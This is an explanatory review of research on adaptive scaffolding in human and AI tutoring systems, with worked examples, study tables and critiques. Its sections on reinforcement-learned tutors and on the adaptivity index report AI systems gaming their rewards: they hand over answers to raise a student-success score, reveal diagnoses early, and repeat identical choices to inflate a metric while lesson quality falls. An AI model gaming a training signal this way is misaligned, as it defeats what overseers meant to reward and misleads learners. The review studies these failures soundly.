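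The evidence for giving help is much stronger than the evidence for adjusting it by this rule. The rule failed its largest direct test, and classroom results give it only qualified support. Its defenders would most like to see an experiment that gives accurate contingent help over weeks to learners who would otherwise fail, then tests them without help, but none of these experiments did that. Such an experiment would be hard to run with human tutors, who follow the rule accurately about 70% of the time.

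## How does a tutoring program decide how much help to give?

A tutor who gives too much help does the student's thinking, and one who gives too little leaves the student stuck. People who build tutoring software call this the assistance dilemma. In 2008 Kenneth Koedinger and three colleagues described it as a fundamental unsolved problem in the science of learning.

Students can make the dilemma worse. Some ask for one hint after another until the program gives them the answer, while others won't ask even when they are lost. Many programs end with a bottom-out hint, which gives the answer so that nobody stays stuck. An impatient student can skip straight to it, but students may stop using a program that never gives the answer. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI assistant's restrictions when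 they had the option. It also cites one in which pupils whose AI only asked questions did the minimum at first and later refused to use it.

With contingent help, the amount doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Although the contingent shift rule failed when human tutors tried it with three-year-olds, a program can at least follow it exactly. The harder part for a program is telling whether the learner has failed or succeeded, because it has only clicks and typed text, while a tutor at the same table can see hesitation, a wrong block or a puzzled look.

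### Hint levels and mastery estimates

Heather and David Wood's QUADRATIC, which gives help only on request, teaches 14- and 15-year-olds how expressions such as (x + n)² expand. It links the algebra to a picture of a square with sides of x + n, divided into a square of area x², two strips of area nx each and a small square of area n². These areas add up to the whole square, so (x + n)² equals x² + 2nx + n².

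*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes five levels of hint. The lowest is automatic feedback on whether a move was right, and the highest demonstrates the next step. If a pupil makes a correct move after a level 3 hint, the next hint is at level 2, but if the pupil asks for more help, it is at level 4. The program therefore chooses the level from correct moves and requests for help, both of which it can detect without guessing what the pupil is thinking.

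The Woods tested QUADRATIC with 42 pupils from two schools. They had worried that weaker pupils would not ask for help, but the pupils who knew less algebra asked more often and got more explicit hints. Among the 20 weakest, those who tended to ask for help when they might have made a mistake remembered the expansion better. Pupils in this group who made more errors tended to do worse, but errors made no difference among the other 22. This is only a correlation in a small group, and the weaker pupils who ask for help may be better learners in other ways. The result is still somewhat reassuring about letting students decide when to get help.

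The Woods also found that a pupil's speed, errors and requests for help together explained 63% of the variation in scores on an algebra test taken beforehand. They suggested that a future program could estimate what a pupil already knows from how the pupil works, without giving a test.

In *Ecolab*, Rosemary Luckin and Benedict du Boulay (1999) took from Vygotsky's zone of proximal development the idea that a child needs a more able partner, and their program, also called Ecolab, acts as that partner. Hou and colleagues report that Ecolab had five levels of help and moved between them much as QUADRATIC did. Luckin and du Boulay's reading of the zone also means a designer must choose tasks the child can't do unaided, because adjusting the help achieves little if the child could have done the task anyway. In *Reflections on the Ecolab and the Zone of Proximal Development*, Luckin and du Boulay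 (2015) write that their interpretation of the zone later shaped research on how a learner's context affects learning.

Other programs decide how much help to give by estimating the student's mastery. A student begins with worked examples that show every step of a solution. As the program gathers evidence that the student knows a step, it leaves that step blank for the student to fill in. If the estimate falls, or the student starts getting the step wrong, the program shows the worked step again.

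The estimate is often a probability. One common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, updates it after each attempt and allows for lucky guesses and careless slips. Suppose a program puts the chance that a student can find a common denominator at 50%. Students who have the skill slip 10% of the time, and students who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. If the student gets the step right, the new estimate is

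(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

If the student gets it wrong, the estimate is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11.

The program then adds a little for whatever the student learned from the attempt. With a threshold of 0.7, the next time it would leave the step blank in the first case and show it worked out in the second.

Mastery estimates take more of a student's past work into account than QUADRATIC's rule does, so a single lucky guess matters less if the program already has a lot of evidence that the student hasn't learned the skill. They also require more preparation, because someone has to divide the subject into skills and say which skill each step needs. All these programs depend on recognizing a correct step, which is fairly easy in algebra exercises but much harder when a student can type anything.

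### CoMeT's ladder of support

A tutor built on a language model can discuss almost any question, but it gets a much vaguer signal of how much help a learner needs, because the learner may answer its question, fix the program without replying, or write about something else. Most chat tutors for programming students avoid this problem by withholding the same thing from everyone. For instance, CodeHelp withholds the solution, and CodeAid withholds runnable code.

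CoMeT, which Hou and colleagues published in September 2026, increases or reduces its help during a conversation. It separates how much of the work the tutor does from how much the learner has to decide beforehand, two things that usually go together. The researchers call the second "metacognitive demand" because it involves planning and checking one's own thinking. They try to keep this demand roughly constant while the tutor's share of the work varies. CoMeT may write a whole program for a learner, but it must first ask the learner to make the decisions the program depends on.

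The researchers list these decisions in advance for each task and leave them open in the instructions. CoMeT then keeps track of two things. One is U, the set of decisions the learner has not yet settled. If a message or a piece of code settles the decisions in a set c, then

new U = U without c.

The other is r, the tutor's current rung on a ladder of support:

- Rung 1: the tutor names the decision and points to the part of the task that answers it.
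- Rung 2: the tutor asks again, with a specific hint that narrows the question.
- Rung 3: the tutor works through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks the learner to apply the idea.
- After rung 3: the tutor concedes. It makes that one decision itself, gives a reason, and builds with that choice.

The update rule for r has three cases:

- If the learner took up the last piece of help, r = 1.
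- If the tutor gave help and the learner did not take it up, r goes up by 1.
- Otherwise r stays the same. This covers questions that the tutor can simply answer.

CoMeT follows the contingent shift rule, but after a success it returns immediately to the lightest help, while QUADRATIC reduces help by only one level.

The program checks whether a learner has settled a decision by using text patterns that the researchers wrote beforehand, so every learner has to meet the same standard. The test for whether a learner has taken up help is looser. A message that settles a decision always counts. If the patterns don't match, the program gets a one-word verdict from a language model on whether the learner has resolved the difficulty, and if the verdict is unclear, a long enough message also counts. The program can therefore reduce its help when a learner has worked seriously on a decision without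 settling it.

One of CoMeT's tasks is a program that works out the cost of a pizza order. A pizza has 8 slices and costs $12. If 53 people want three slices each, they need 159 slices, or 19.875 pizzas. The learner has to make three decisions that the instructions leave open:

- Rounding: whether to order 19 pizzas or 20.
- Cost: whether to compare the budget with the exact figure, $238.50, or with the price of 20 pizzas, $240. On a budget of $239 these give opposite answers.
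- Limit: whether an order that costs exactly the budget is within it.

The invented session below follows the algorithm through all three. The last two columns give the rung and the unsettled set after each turn.

| Turn | What the learner does | What the tutor does | Rung | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the tutor to write the program | Asks what to do with a fraction of a pizza, and points to the rule against ordering part of one | 1 | rounding, cost, limit |
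| 2 | Tells the tutor to get on with it | Asks how many slices 19 pizzas would provide | 2 | rounding, cost, limit |
| 3 | Works out that 19 pizzas give 152 slices, but doesn't say how many to order | Asks how many pizzas the program should order | 1 | rounding, cost, limit |
| 4 | Says to round up to 20 | Asks which cost to compare with the budget, and points to the rule about cost | 1 | cost, limit |
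| 5 | Asks how to round up in Python | Answers the question | 1 | cost, limit |
| 6 | Has no idea which cost to use | Asks whether a shop could charge $238.50 for this order | 2 | cost, limit |
| 7 | Asks the tutor to choose | Describes 45 people who have to pay for two 40-seat coaches, and asks what that suggests about the pizzas | 3 | cost, limit |
| 8 | Asks the tutor to choose again | Concedes: uses $240, because shops sell whole pizzas, and writes that part | back to 1 | limit |
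| 9 | Asks for the rest | Asks what to print if the cost equals the budget | 1 | limit |
| 10 | Says the order still fits | Finishes the program | 1 | none |

The rung falls at turn 3, although the learner has not settled any decision. It stays the same at turn 5 because the learner asked for a fact, not a decision. Rewording the request at turn 7 would not have restarted the ladder, because requests for help and requests for the tutor to do the work are counted together. Under these rules alone, a learner who refused to answer any question would get the whole program after 12 messages, four for each decision.

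Some details of the published design are inconsistent. Hou and colleagues describe three questions before a concession, and their logs show all three, but the prompts they print for the rungs call for a concession after two. They also describe a return to rung 1 after a concession, but their pseudocode leaves it out.

### What 131 adults did with three tutors

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two simpler tutors that used the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The answering tutor wrote whatever the learner asked for and made any open decisions itself. The question-only tutor could reword a question but never make it easier. Under a safety rule, CoMeT and the question-only tutor both relented if the learner said they were giving up or had gone through a set number of rounds of support.

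The researchers recruited 162 adults, and 131 finished all three tasks: the pizza order, a bus-fare calculator and a staffing plan for a library. Each person used a different tutor for each task, and the researchers varied the order of the tutors. The first three rows of the table show average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | CoMeT | Answering tutor | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard learners had to think | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
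| How hard they thought about the approach | 3.28 | 2.95 | 3.27 |
| Frustration | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Sessions where the learner asked the tutor to build something | 50% | 51% | 24% |
| Sessions where the tutor put its own plan or code in the learner's workspace | 48% | 24% | 9% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 25.3 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Sessions that ended with the full answer given away | 6% | 60% | 16% |

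Learners rated their mental effort about as high with CoMeT as with the question-only tutor, and higher than with the answering tutor, even though CoMeT wrote the most code. This is the main support for the idea that a tutor can do more of the work without reducing the learner's effort. But these are self-ratings, and answering a string of questions is tiring whether or not the questions teach anything.

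Frustration with CoMeT fell between the levels for the other two tutors. But when the researchers asked at the end which tutor was the most frustrating, 40 people named CoMeT, 40 named the question-only tutor and 18 named the answering tutor. People also sent about 17 messages in CoMeT sessions, compared with 5 to the answering tutor, so the extra thinking took much more typing.

The reported rates of giving away the full answer, 6% of sessions for CoMeT and 60% for the answering tutor, measure different things and make CoMeT look better than it should. Hou and colleagues counted every session in which the answering tutor produced a complete program, but for CoMeT and the question-only tutor they counted only sessions in which the safety rule released the answer. CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did (0.89 per session against 0.84), usually after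 questions about the open decisions, which fits its design. CoMeT can be compared fairly with the question-only tutor, which had the same safety rule. The rule released the answer in 6% of CoMeT's sessions and 16% of the question-only tutor's, and CoMeT's learners showed signs of distress about half as often.

Hou and colleagues did not include a tutor that gave the same hints on a fixed schedule. Unlike the other two tutors, CoMeT gives hints, works through similar cases, and gives way one decision at a time. Any of these differences might explain the lower frustration, with or without adjusting to the learner. The 1978 experiment on the contingent shift rule did have its swing group for comparison. Hou and colleagues also did not test people afterwards without the tutor, so their results describe how people worked, not what they learned. They propose a course-long study with a delayed test.

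### When it was safe to reduce the help

CoMeT went back to rung 1 on 551 occasions. Of the 515 that the researchers examined, only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. Many of the others followed a plan or program that the learner had pasted in without comment. A rule that reduces help only after a correct answer would miss these cases.

To judge whether a reduction had been safe, the researchers checked whether the tutor later had to concede any of the decisions that were still open. They then compared this with what the learner had just written:

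| What the learner had just done | Open decisions the tutor later conceded |
|---|---|
| Explained the decision | 30% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 26% |
| Said they were fine or had finished | 20% |
| Asked the tutor to build it | 34% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 65% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the tutor should consider whether a message is about the decision in question, not how much it says. Overall, the tutor later conceded 29% of open decisions after on-target messages and 40% after other messages. CoMeT's length test would let through a long, careful message about the wrong decision.

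The general point seems right, but the details are less certain. The 65% comes from only 20 decisions. The tutor can also concede a decision only to a learner who keeps asking about it, so one who writes "it's fine" and then stops replying produces no concession, even if they have misunderstood everything. This might be why the messages with the least content look the safest. Testing this would require checking the decisions in each learner's finished program or asking the learner to explain them later.

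### Separating the evidence from the help

CoMeT assesses the learner from the latest message and the code so far. A group at Vanderbilt University has built tutors in which one part of the program collects evidence about the student and another uses that evidence to choose what help to give.

Cohn, Rayala and colleagues tried the first of these, Inquizzitor, in 2025 with 104 sixth-graders who were redesigning a schoolyard to reduce rainwater runoff (*A Theory of Adaptive Scaffolding for LLM-Based Pedagogical Agents*). The students wrote answers to short tests about runoff, a faulty program and a fair comparison of designs. The assessment part of Inquizzitor used GPT-4o to mark each answer against a rubric, quoting the student's words as evidence for the score. The second part used the scores, evidence and conversation so far to talk the student through what to improve. It was instructed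 to identify gaps in the student's knowledge, be encouraging and suggest next steps.

Inquizzitor's marks agreed closely with those of human markers. Agreement on the three tests was 0.96, 0.96 and 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. The marks matched exactly 72% to 86% of the time.

The choice of help was less accurate. Another language model, which the researchers had checked against their own ratings, judged Inquizzitor's first message to be at the right level for the student in 59%, 66% and 62% of conversations on the three tests. In some of the other conversations, Inquizzitor explained something the student had already mastered, which happened in about a third of conversations on the last test. More than half of its messages offered no next step. So good evidence about a student did not guarantee suitable help, but because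 separate parts of the program handled the evidence and the help, the researchers could see which one needed work.

Students mostly liked Inquizzitor and rated its helpfulness 3.8 out of 5. Many tried to talk it into raising their marks, but it did so less than 1% of the time. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether students learned more with Inquizzitor than without it.

Copa, the group's next tutor, gathers much more evidence. It works inside C2STEM, a program in which pairs of high-school students write code to simulate moving objects such as trucks and drones. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which four agents running on GPT-5 carry out three stages: evidence, decision and feedback.

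Three agents handle the evidence and work in the background while the students build:

- The strategy agent looks at recent actions, the last ten in the version the group describes in most detail. It separates students who make changes and test them from those who keep building without a test.
- The assessment agent uses this and the current code to label the pair's state, for example as exploring or struggling.
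- The knowledge agent compares the code with an expert's version and looks up the physics or programming ideas that would help close the gap.

The fourth agent talks to the students, but only when they write to it. It classifies their message, combines that with the other agents' findings and picks one of several policies, such as probing what they understand, suggesting an action or pushing them to go further. It then writes a reply that fits the policy. The other agents have already done most of the analysis, so the students don't have to wait for it.

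Each agent records its reasons, so a teacher can trace a reply back to what the students did. The researchers found that, in these records, the text at each stage matched the text at the next far better than randomly shuffled text did. This shows that the stages are connected, but it can't prove that an agent's stated reasons produced its choice.

The knowledge agent's comparison measures how much of the task is left, although it is supposed to estimate the students' zone of proximal development. Two pairs of students with the same unfinished code could need very different amounts of help to complete it. Copa could estimate the zone better by recording how explicit its hints had to be, as Aljaafreh did.

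### Copa in a classroom

Cohn, Guo and colleagues report results from 33 pairs of students, but Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning*, explain that the study had 11 pairs, each working on three tasks. The later paper covers the same classroom and renames the tutor CoSMoAgent. With so few pairs, the correlations below are best read as descriptions of one class.

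As a pair's code improved, the tutor probed less (a correlation of −0.34) and more often suggested actions (0.33) and pushed the students further (0.42). In one session, a pair had nothing working yet and reported that their truck was starting in the wrong place. The tutor asked what would happen if the starting values were set only after the simulation had begun. When the pair had met 65% of the requirements, it suggested using a speed-limit variable, and once the truck worked, it suggested changing some values to see what would happen.

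CoMeT starts with a question and becomes more explicit only if the learner is stuck. Copa tended to ask questions when students were furthest from a solution and to become more direct as they got closer, which is nearly the reverse of the contingent shift rule. The researchers call this pattern fading, but suggesting a specific action is more help than asking a question. Probing first can make sense, because the tutor needs to know what a pair understands. But a pair who can't answer the probe need something else next, and students complained when they didn't get it. One wrote that when they were very lost and asked for a walk-through, "all [CoSMoAgent] did was ask us questions."

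In the exit survey, students rated the tutor 3.88 out of 5 for asking questions that made them think, but only 2.77 for making useful suggestions and 2.69 for understanding what they were doing. Three teachers who discussed the findings with the researchers thought that ChatGPT had taught students to expect immediate answers. The researchers call the tension between being useful and leaving the thinking to students the "helpfulness paradox", which is similar to the assistance dilemma.

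Students also asked for less help as they progressed, with 59% of requests coming before a pair had met 40% of a task's requirements. Cohn and colleagues interpret this as growing independence, which it may be, but students may also have had fewer questions because there was less left to do.

Two pairs whom the researchers followed closely show how little can be learned from the number of requests. One pair wrote to the tutor 7 times over the three tasks and the other 48 times. Between tests taken before and after the project, the first pair gained 52% of the marks they had initially missed, and the second gained 45%. The second pair had started with lower scores. By the end they were often acting on the tutor's suggestions without testing their code between changes, so the help may have moved them through the task faster than they could make sense of it.

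Another pair asked how to calculate a falling package's vertical displacement, and the tutor replied with a question about what affects vertical movement. The question got the students talking to each other, as the tutor's designers wanted, though one wrongly suggested that gravity is how far something moves. They then made 288 changes and tests without asking for help again. When they came back to have their work checked, the code still handled the package's speed and position incorrectly. A program that treated the lack of help requests as a sign of mastery would have overestimated their understanding.

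## Do language-model tutors scaffold, and can they be trained to?

CoMeT adjusts its help using rules that its designers wrote around a language model. Most students who ask AI for help with their work instead type a question into a general chatbot, and the amount of help they get depends on how the model usually responds.

### What a model does without teaching instructions

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university. The students used the chatbot for seven programming assignments. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its only instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." They assigned each reply a level from 0 to 4, according to how directly it helped.

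| Level | What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Minimal | Gives no real help | Declines to do the assignment | 2.2% |
| 1: Prompting | Asks the student to think or try, without pointing anywhere | Asks what happens if the learning rate is too high | 2.0% |
| 2: Hinting | Points to an idea or to where the mistake is | Suggests that the problem is in the loss function | 0.3% |
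| 3: Explaining | Explains an approach that the student still has to apply | Explains how cross-validation works | 40.3% |
| 4: Solving | Gives a complete solution to the student's own task | Writes a search function with the student's variables | 55.2% |

More than 95% of the replies explained or solved. GPT-4o-mini also assigned the levels, and it agreed with human markers on about three-quarters of a sample of 300. It labelled 57 replies as explanations that the humans considered solutions, and made the opposite mistake 9 times, so the true share of solutions is probably higher than 55%. It missed both hints the humans found, so the 0.3% figure is unreliable. But the humans put only 9 of the 300 replies below level 3, even though the sample deliberately included extra replies of the rarer kinds.

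Lee and colleagues call their measure "scaffolding level", but the name is misleading because a reply that gives the whole program gets the top score. The scale measures how much help a reply gives, not whether that help was contingent, so it can't show whether the model scaffolded. Still, a tutor that almost never gives hints or asks questions has very little room to reduce its help.

The level of help was related to what students wrote next. The most common next message was a request for the chatbot to write something else after a complete solution (30%) and a question about a concept after an explanation (41%). Students who want code written tend to get code and then want more of it, which could explain much of this pattern. Among students who had just asked the chatbot to write something, 48% made another such request after a solution and 47% after an explanation. Some smaller differences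 remained, which could come from the difficulty of the task or from the students themselves.

The students also took three exams without the chatbot. Their earlier marks and the kinds of messages they sent explained between 12% and 30% of the variation in exam scores. Adding the average level of help explained only another one or two percentage points, which could be chance. The study could not rule out an effect of the level of help on learning, because nearly all the students got a great deal of help and there were few lightly helped students for comparison.

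### Prompting a model to teach

A prompt that describes good teaching changes what a model writes. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaffolding Language Learning via Multi-modal Tutoring Systems with Pedagogical Instructions*, where GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, played a primary school teacher helping a child describe a picture. Four versions of the prompt each drew on a theory of learning, one of them the zone of proximal development, and a fifth used no theory. The researchers typed the children's side of the conversation, playing both strong and weak pupils.

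With any of the four theories in its prompt, the model gave weak pupils more hints, explanations and encouragement than strong ones. Without a theory, it mostly gave stuck pupils the answer. But no children took part, and the researchers counted the types of help without checking whether each was right for that moment.

*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies how a teacher chooses what to teach. In its task, a learner travels from top to bottom through a map of circles joined by one-way lines, collecting the points each circle is worth. The learner knows only some of the lines and takes the best route among those. The teacher sees the whole map and the learner's route, and may reveal one line.

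Suppose the learner passes through circles worth 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4 points. The map also has a line from the second of these circles to one worth 3. A learner who knew about that line would have taken it, so the teacher can infer that the learner doesn't know about it. Revealing the line raises the total to 6.

A teacher who reasons this way considers everything the learner might know, and works out

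value of revealing a line = sum over possible states of knowledge of (probability of that state, given the route) × (points the learner would gain from the line in that state).

A simpler strategy is to ignore the learner and reveal whichever line joins the most valuable circles. In the example this leads to the same line, so the researchers also used maps on which it leads to a bad choice.

They fitted both strategies, and several others, to the choices of 12 language models. The careful strategy, which they call the Bayes-Optimal Teacher, best described most models. Human teachers had been more evenly split between reasoning about the learner and using shortcuts. A good fit does not prove that a model represents what the learner knows, because the model might have learned a more elaborate shortcut that usually gives the same answer.

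The researchers then added a step to 15 practice rounds. Before teaching, some models had to name three lines that the learner probably didn't know, and others had to name three lines connected to the most valuable circles. Five test rounds followed without the extra step. In an earlier experiment, people who practised the first step taught better, even after the practice ended. The language models carried out both steps correctly, but their teaching did not reliably improve, and several models got worse, mostly after the second step.

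Many of the models were already close to the best possible score, which left little room for improvement but can't explain why some declined. A tutoring prompt that tells a model to diagnose the student first may therefore produce a sensible diagnosis without improving the teaching.

The only way to help in this game is to tell the learner something. The game therefore tests whether a model can find what a learner is missing, which most of these models did well, but not whether it can hold back. GPT-4o-mini's replies to the programming students suggest that holding back is harder.

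### Rewarding a tutor for good teaching

Developers can train a model to tutor instead of prompting it. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a tutor, each attempt is a whole conversation, with a second language model playing the student.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 maths problems. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve about a quarter of them alone. After each conversation, the student tried the problem eight times. Other models judged whether the tutor had given too much away and whether it had behaved like a good teacher, for instance by letting the student do most of the talking. The reward was

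reward = share of the student's attempts that were correct − λ if any judge rejected the conversation.

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the reward drops for bad teaching. Suppose one tutor states the answer and the student then gets all eight attempts right, while another gives hints and the student gets four right. With λ at 0, the first tutor's reward is 1 and the second's is 0.5, so training favours stating the answer. With λ at 0.75, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.25 and the second's stays at 0.5, so training favours giving hints.

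The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems. The table shows how much more often the student solved a problem after the conversation than before, in percentage points, and how often the tutor gave the solution away.

| Tutor | Rise in problems solved | Solutions given away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Preference training | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
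| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

For preference training, the researchers scored the untrained tutor's conversations, paired better ones with worse ones, and used 36,000 pairs to train the model to make the better conversation more likely. The tutor then gave away slightly more solutions than before. Reinforcement learning may have worked better because it keeps scoring new conversations as the tutor changes, whereas all the preference pairs came from the untrained tutor.

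Raising λ generally made the tutor give away less, although it leaked more solutions at λ = 1 than at 0.75. The student's gains mean little by themselves because the student was retested on the same problem with the conversation still in its prompt, so it could copy an answer. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), which describes a tutor for medical students, similarly reports that a reward for reaching the right diagnosis taught the tutor to reveal it early.

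The judges could also miss bad teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation with the λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of its squaring key and gets 9, and the student must find what the answer should have been. The original number was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor tells the student that the original number must be 9², asks for the value of 9², and then congratulates the student on finding the final answer, 81. The tutor did the main step for the student and taught the wrong answer. The judges' two sets of instructions covered giving too much away and teaching style, but not whether the tutor was correct. A wrong lesson could lower the reward only if the student then got the problem wrong.

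### How MathTutorBench scores a reply

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares models on seven tasks. Two test knowledge of maths by having the model solve a problem and break it into guiding questions. Three test understanding of the student by having the model judge whether a solution is right, find the first mistake and reach the correct answer despite it. In the last two, the model writes the next reply in a real tutoring conversation, once with a simple prompt and once with a prompt that lists good teaching behaviour.

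There is no single right reply to a student, so the researchers trained a small model to score replies. In its training pairs, replies ranked higher if they asked a useful question or probed the student's understanding, and lower if they contained part of the solution. On 482 pairs in which an expert had rewritten a novice tutor's reply, the scorer picked the expert's version 84% of the time, while general models given judging instructions did so less than 70% of the time. A tutor's result is its win rate, the share of its replies that the scorer rates above the human teacher's.

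Models that were good at maths were not necessarily good at teaching it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of 6%. GPT-4o solved 90% and had a win rate of 50%, which rose to 82% with the longer prompt. In longer conversations, its win rate fell to 46% with the shorter prompt and 70% with the longer one. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found much the same imbalance in a wider benchmark for school maths, where leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply principles of teaching.

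Reinforcement learning helped on this test too, although its reward did not include the MathTutorBench score. With λ at 1.25, the tutor's win rate with the simple prompt rose from 37% to 57%, while its accuracy at solving problems fell from 87% to 83%.

However, the scorer judges one reply at a time. A tutor who demonstrates a step after three failed hints is following the contingent shift rule, and would probably lose marks for it. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria behind four such evaluations, including MathTutorBench. All four reward things the tutor does: withholding the answer, addressing the student's particular mistake, asking guiding questions, giving small hints and staying on topic.

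Neagu and colleagues measured the behavior of both tutors and students in 9,490 conversations from nine datasets. Students using real educational chatbots took up the tutor's questions and suggestions much less than students in benchmark conversations. Many ignored a guiding question and repeated their own. The researchers note that this may be reasonable, because the student may want something other than a lesson. A tutor can still score well for asking guiding questions when students don't answer them.

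### Hiding the tutor's words from the student

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changes the test that produces the reward. After the conversation, the simulated student gets a new problem that works the same way but has different numbers or a different story. It can see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's. The answer to the first problem therefore doesn't help, and a method helps only if the student wrote it out.

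The reward compares the student's success on the new problem before and after the conversation, as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before).

A student who goes from 20% to 60% has a gain of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. If the student does worse after the conversation, the reward is just the change in score, which is negative.

Even with this test, a tutor trained on the gain alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, and its student gained just as much as the students of tutors that didn't. Handing over the solution neither raised nor lowered the reward, so training did not discourage it. The researchers therefore had another model check that everything the tutor states is correct and that the tutor does not hand over the solution. A conversation that fails either check gets a fixed penalty. The first check should catch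 mistakes like the one about the calculator.

The full method worked with models of several sizes. On one set of conversations, the smallest model's win rate over human teachers rose from 30% to 78%, and the largest model's from 82% to 89%. The trained tutors also asked students to justify their answers more than twice as often, although the reward did not explicitly include this.

Training also reduced fading, making the tutors less likely to step back and give the student independent work. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the length of their conversations, each of which covers a single problem. Training therefore does not reward a tutor for withdrawing help so that the student can work alone later.

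These methods also depend on how realistic the simulated student is. Llama-3.1-8B makes real mistakes, but they may differ from a child's. In a small chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) found that a model trained to imitate students produced a better-rated tutor than GPT-5.4 prompted to play a student.

### When a higher score meant worse lessons

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, defined a score for how well a tutor adapts and trained the tutor to raise it. The score rose, but educators thought the teaching got worse.

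Their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index scores a lesson plan of five activities, which the tutor writes after reading a short description of a learner. For each activity, the tutor chooses one of four options for each of five decisions: how complex the content is, what kind of thinking the task needs, how to support the learner, how the learner takes part, and how to approach the subject. The researchers' tables, based on theories of learning, rate each option from −1 to +1 for a particular kind of learner or situation. The score for a decision is the average of two or three of these ratings, and the index is the average over all 25 decisions.

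Take a novice who is working with a guide. The tables rate the four kinds of support like this:

| Support | Rating for guided work | Rating for a novice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive guidance | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.25 |
| Complementary support | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Facilitative coaching | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Autonomy-supportive | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

A tutor who wanted to fade the help might start with directive guidance, use complementary support twice, move to coaching and end by leaving the learner to work independently. The plan's score for support is

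(0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 − 0.75) / 5 = 0.20.

A tutor who chose complementary support all five times would score 0.75. No other plan can match it, because the score is an average and every other choice earns less. Order doesn't affect the score, so a plan that began by leaving a novice alone and ended with directive guidance would also score 0.20, although it is the reverse of fading.

Updating the learner's description would not fix this example, because repeating complementary support would still score highest. If the novice has become well informed by the third activity, complementary support again scores 0.75 in the tables, compared with 0.5 for coaching and 0.25 for autonomy.

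The researchers first had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plan lessons for 2,000 invented learners. Its average index was +0.29, and its choices of support were hardly better than random ones. They could not retrain Gemini, so they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 of the cases, each with the highest-scoring option filled in for every decision.

Thirty-one educators then rated Gemini's plans for 38 learners from 1 to 5. These were the 30 learners for whom Gemini had scored lowest and 8 for whom it had scored highest. The educators all had a degree in education and were taking a graduate course on AI in education. Several weeks later they rated plans for the same learners again, with the fine-tuned model's plans replacing Gemini's in the 30 lowest-scoring cases. They did not know about the index or which plans had changed.

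On those 30 cases the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings of the 8 unchanged plans changed little, from 4.39 to 4.51, so the educators had not simply become stricter. Within every plan, the fine-tuned model had made each of the five decisions the same way for all five activities, and it did the same for 200 new learners. For one decision, the kind of thinking a task needs, it chose repeated practice for all 200. Its score on that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index rose because its scores on the other four improved.

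Repetition caused less of the damage than the experiment suggests. The fine-tuned model also described its activities in stock phrases from its training examples, which hardly mentioned the learner, and the educators read those descriptions. Only about a fifth to a quarter of their comments on the weakest aspect of the new plans mentioned repetition, though the plans that drew this complaint were rated much lower (2.2 against 3.2). The repetition was already in the training examples, because the researchers had filled in the highest-scoring options, so the model did not discover it on its own.

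Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure can be a bad training target. That may be true, but it is doubtful that their index is a valid measure. Before any fine-tuning, the educators' ratings had no clear relation to the index, and the educators rated Gemini's lowest-scoring plans as highly as its highest-scoring ones. This could be because they gave nearly every plan a 4 or a 5, but the ratings still provide no evidence that the index measured what they valued.

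They also extend the argument to the reward used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, but it fits badly there. The judges behind that reward read a whole conversation and can penalize how it develops, whereas the index adds up choices regardless of order. The arithmetic does apply to any score that averages separate decisions about a learner who never changes.

The researchers tried two fixes. Training the model on one decision at a time while leaving the others varied kept at most about a third of the gain in the index. Rescoring the plans for a learner who advances during the lesson cut the fine-tuned plans' advantage from 0.37 to 0.07, but the new scores did not match the educators' opinions any better.

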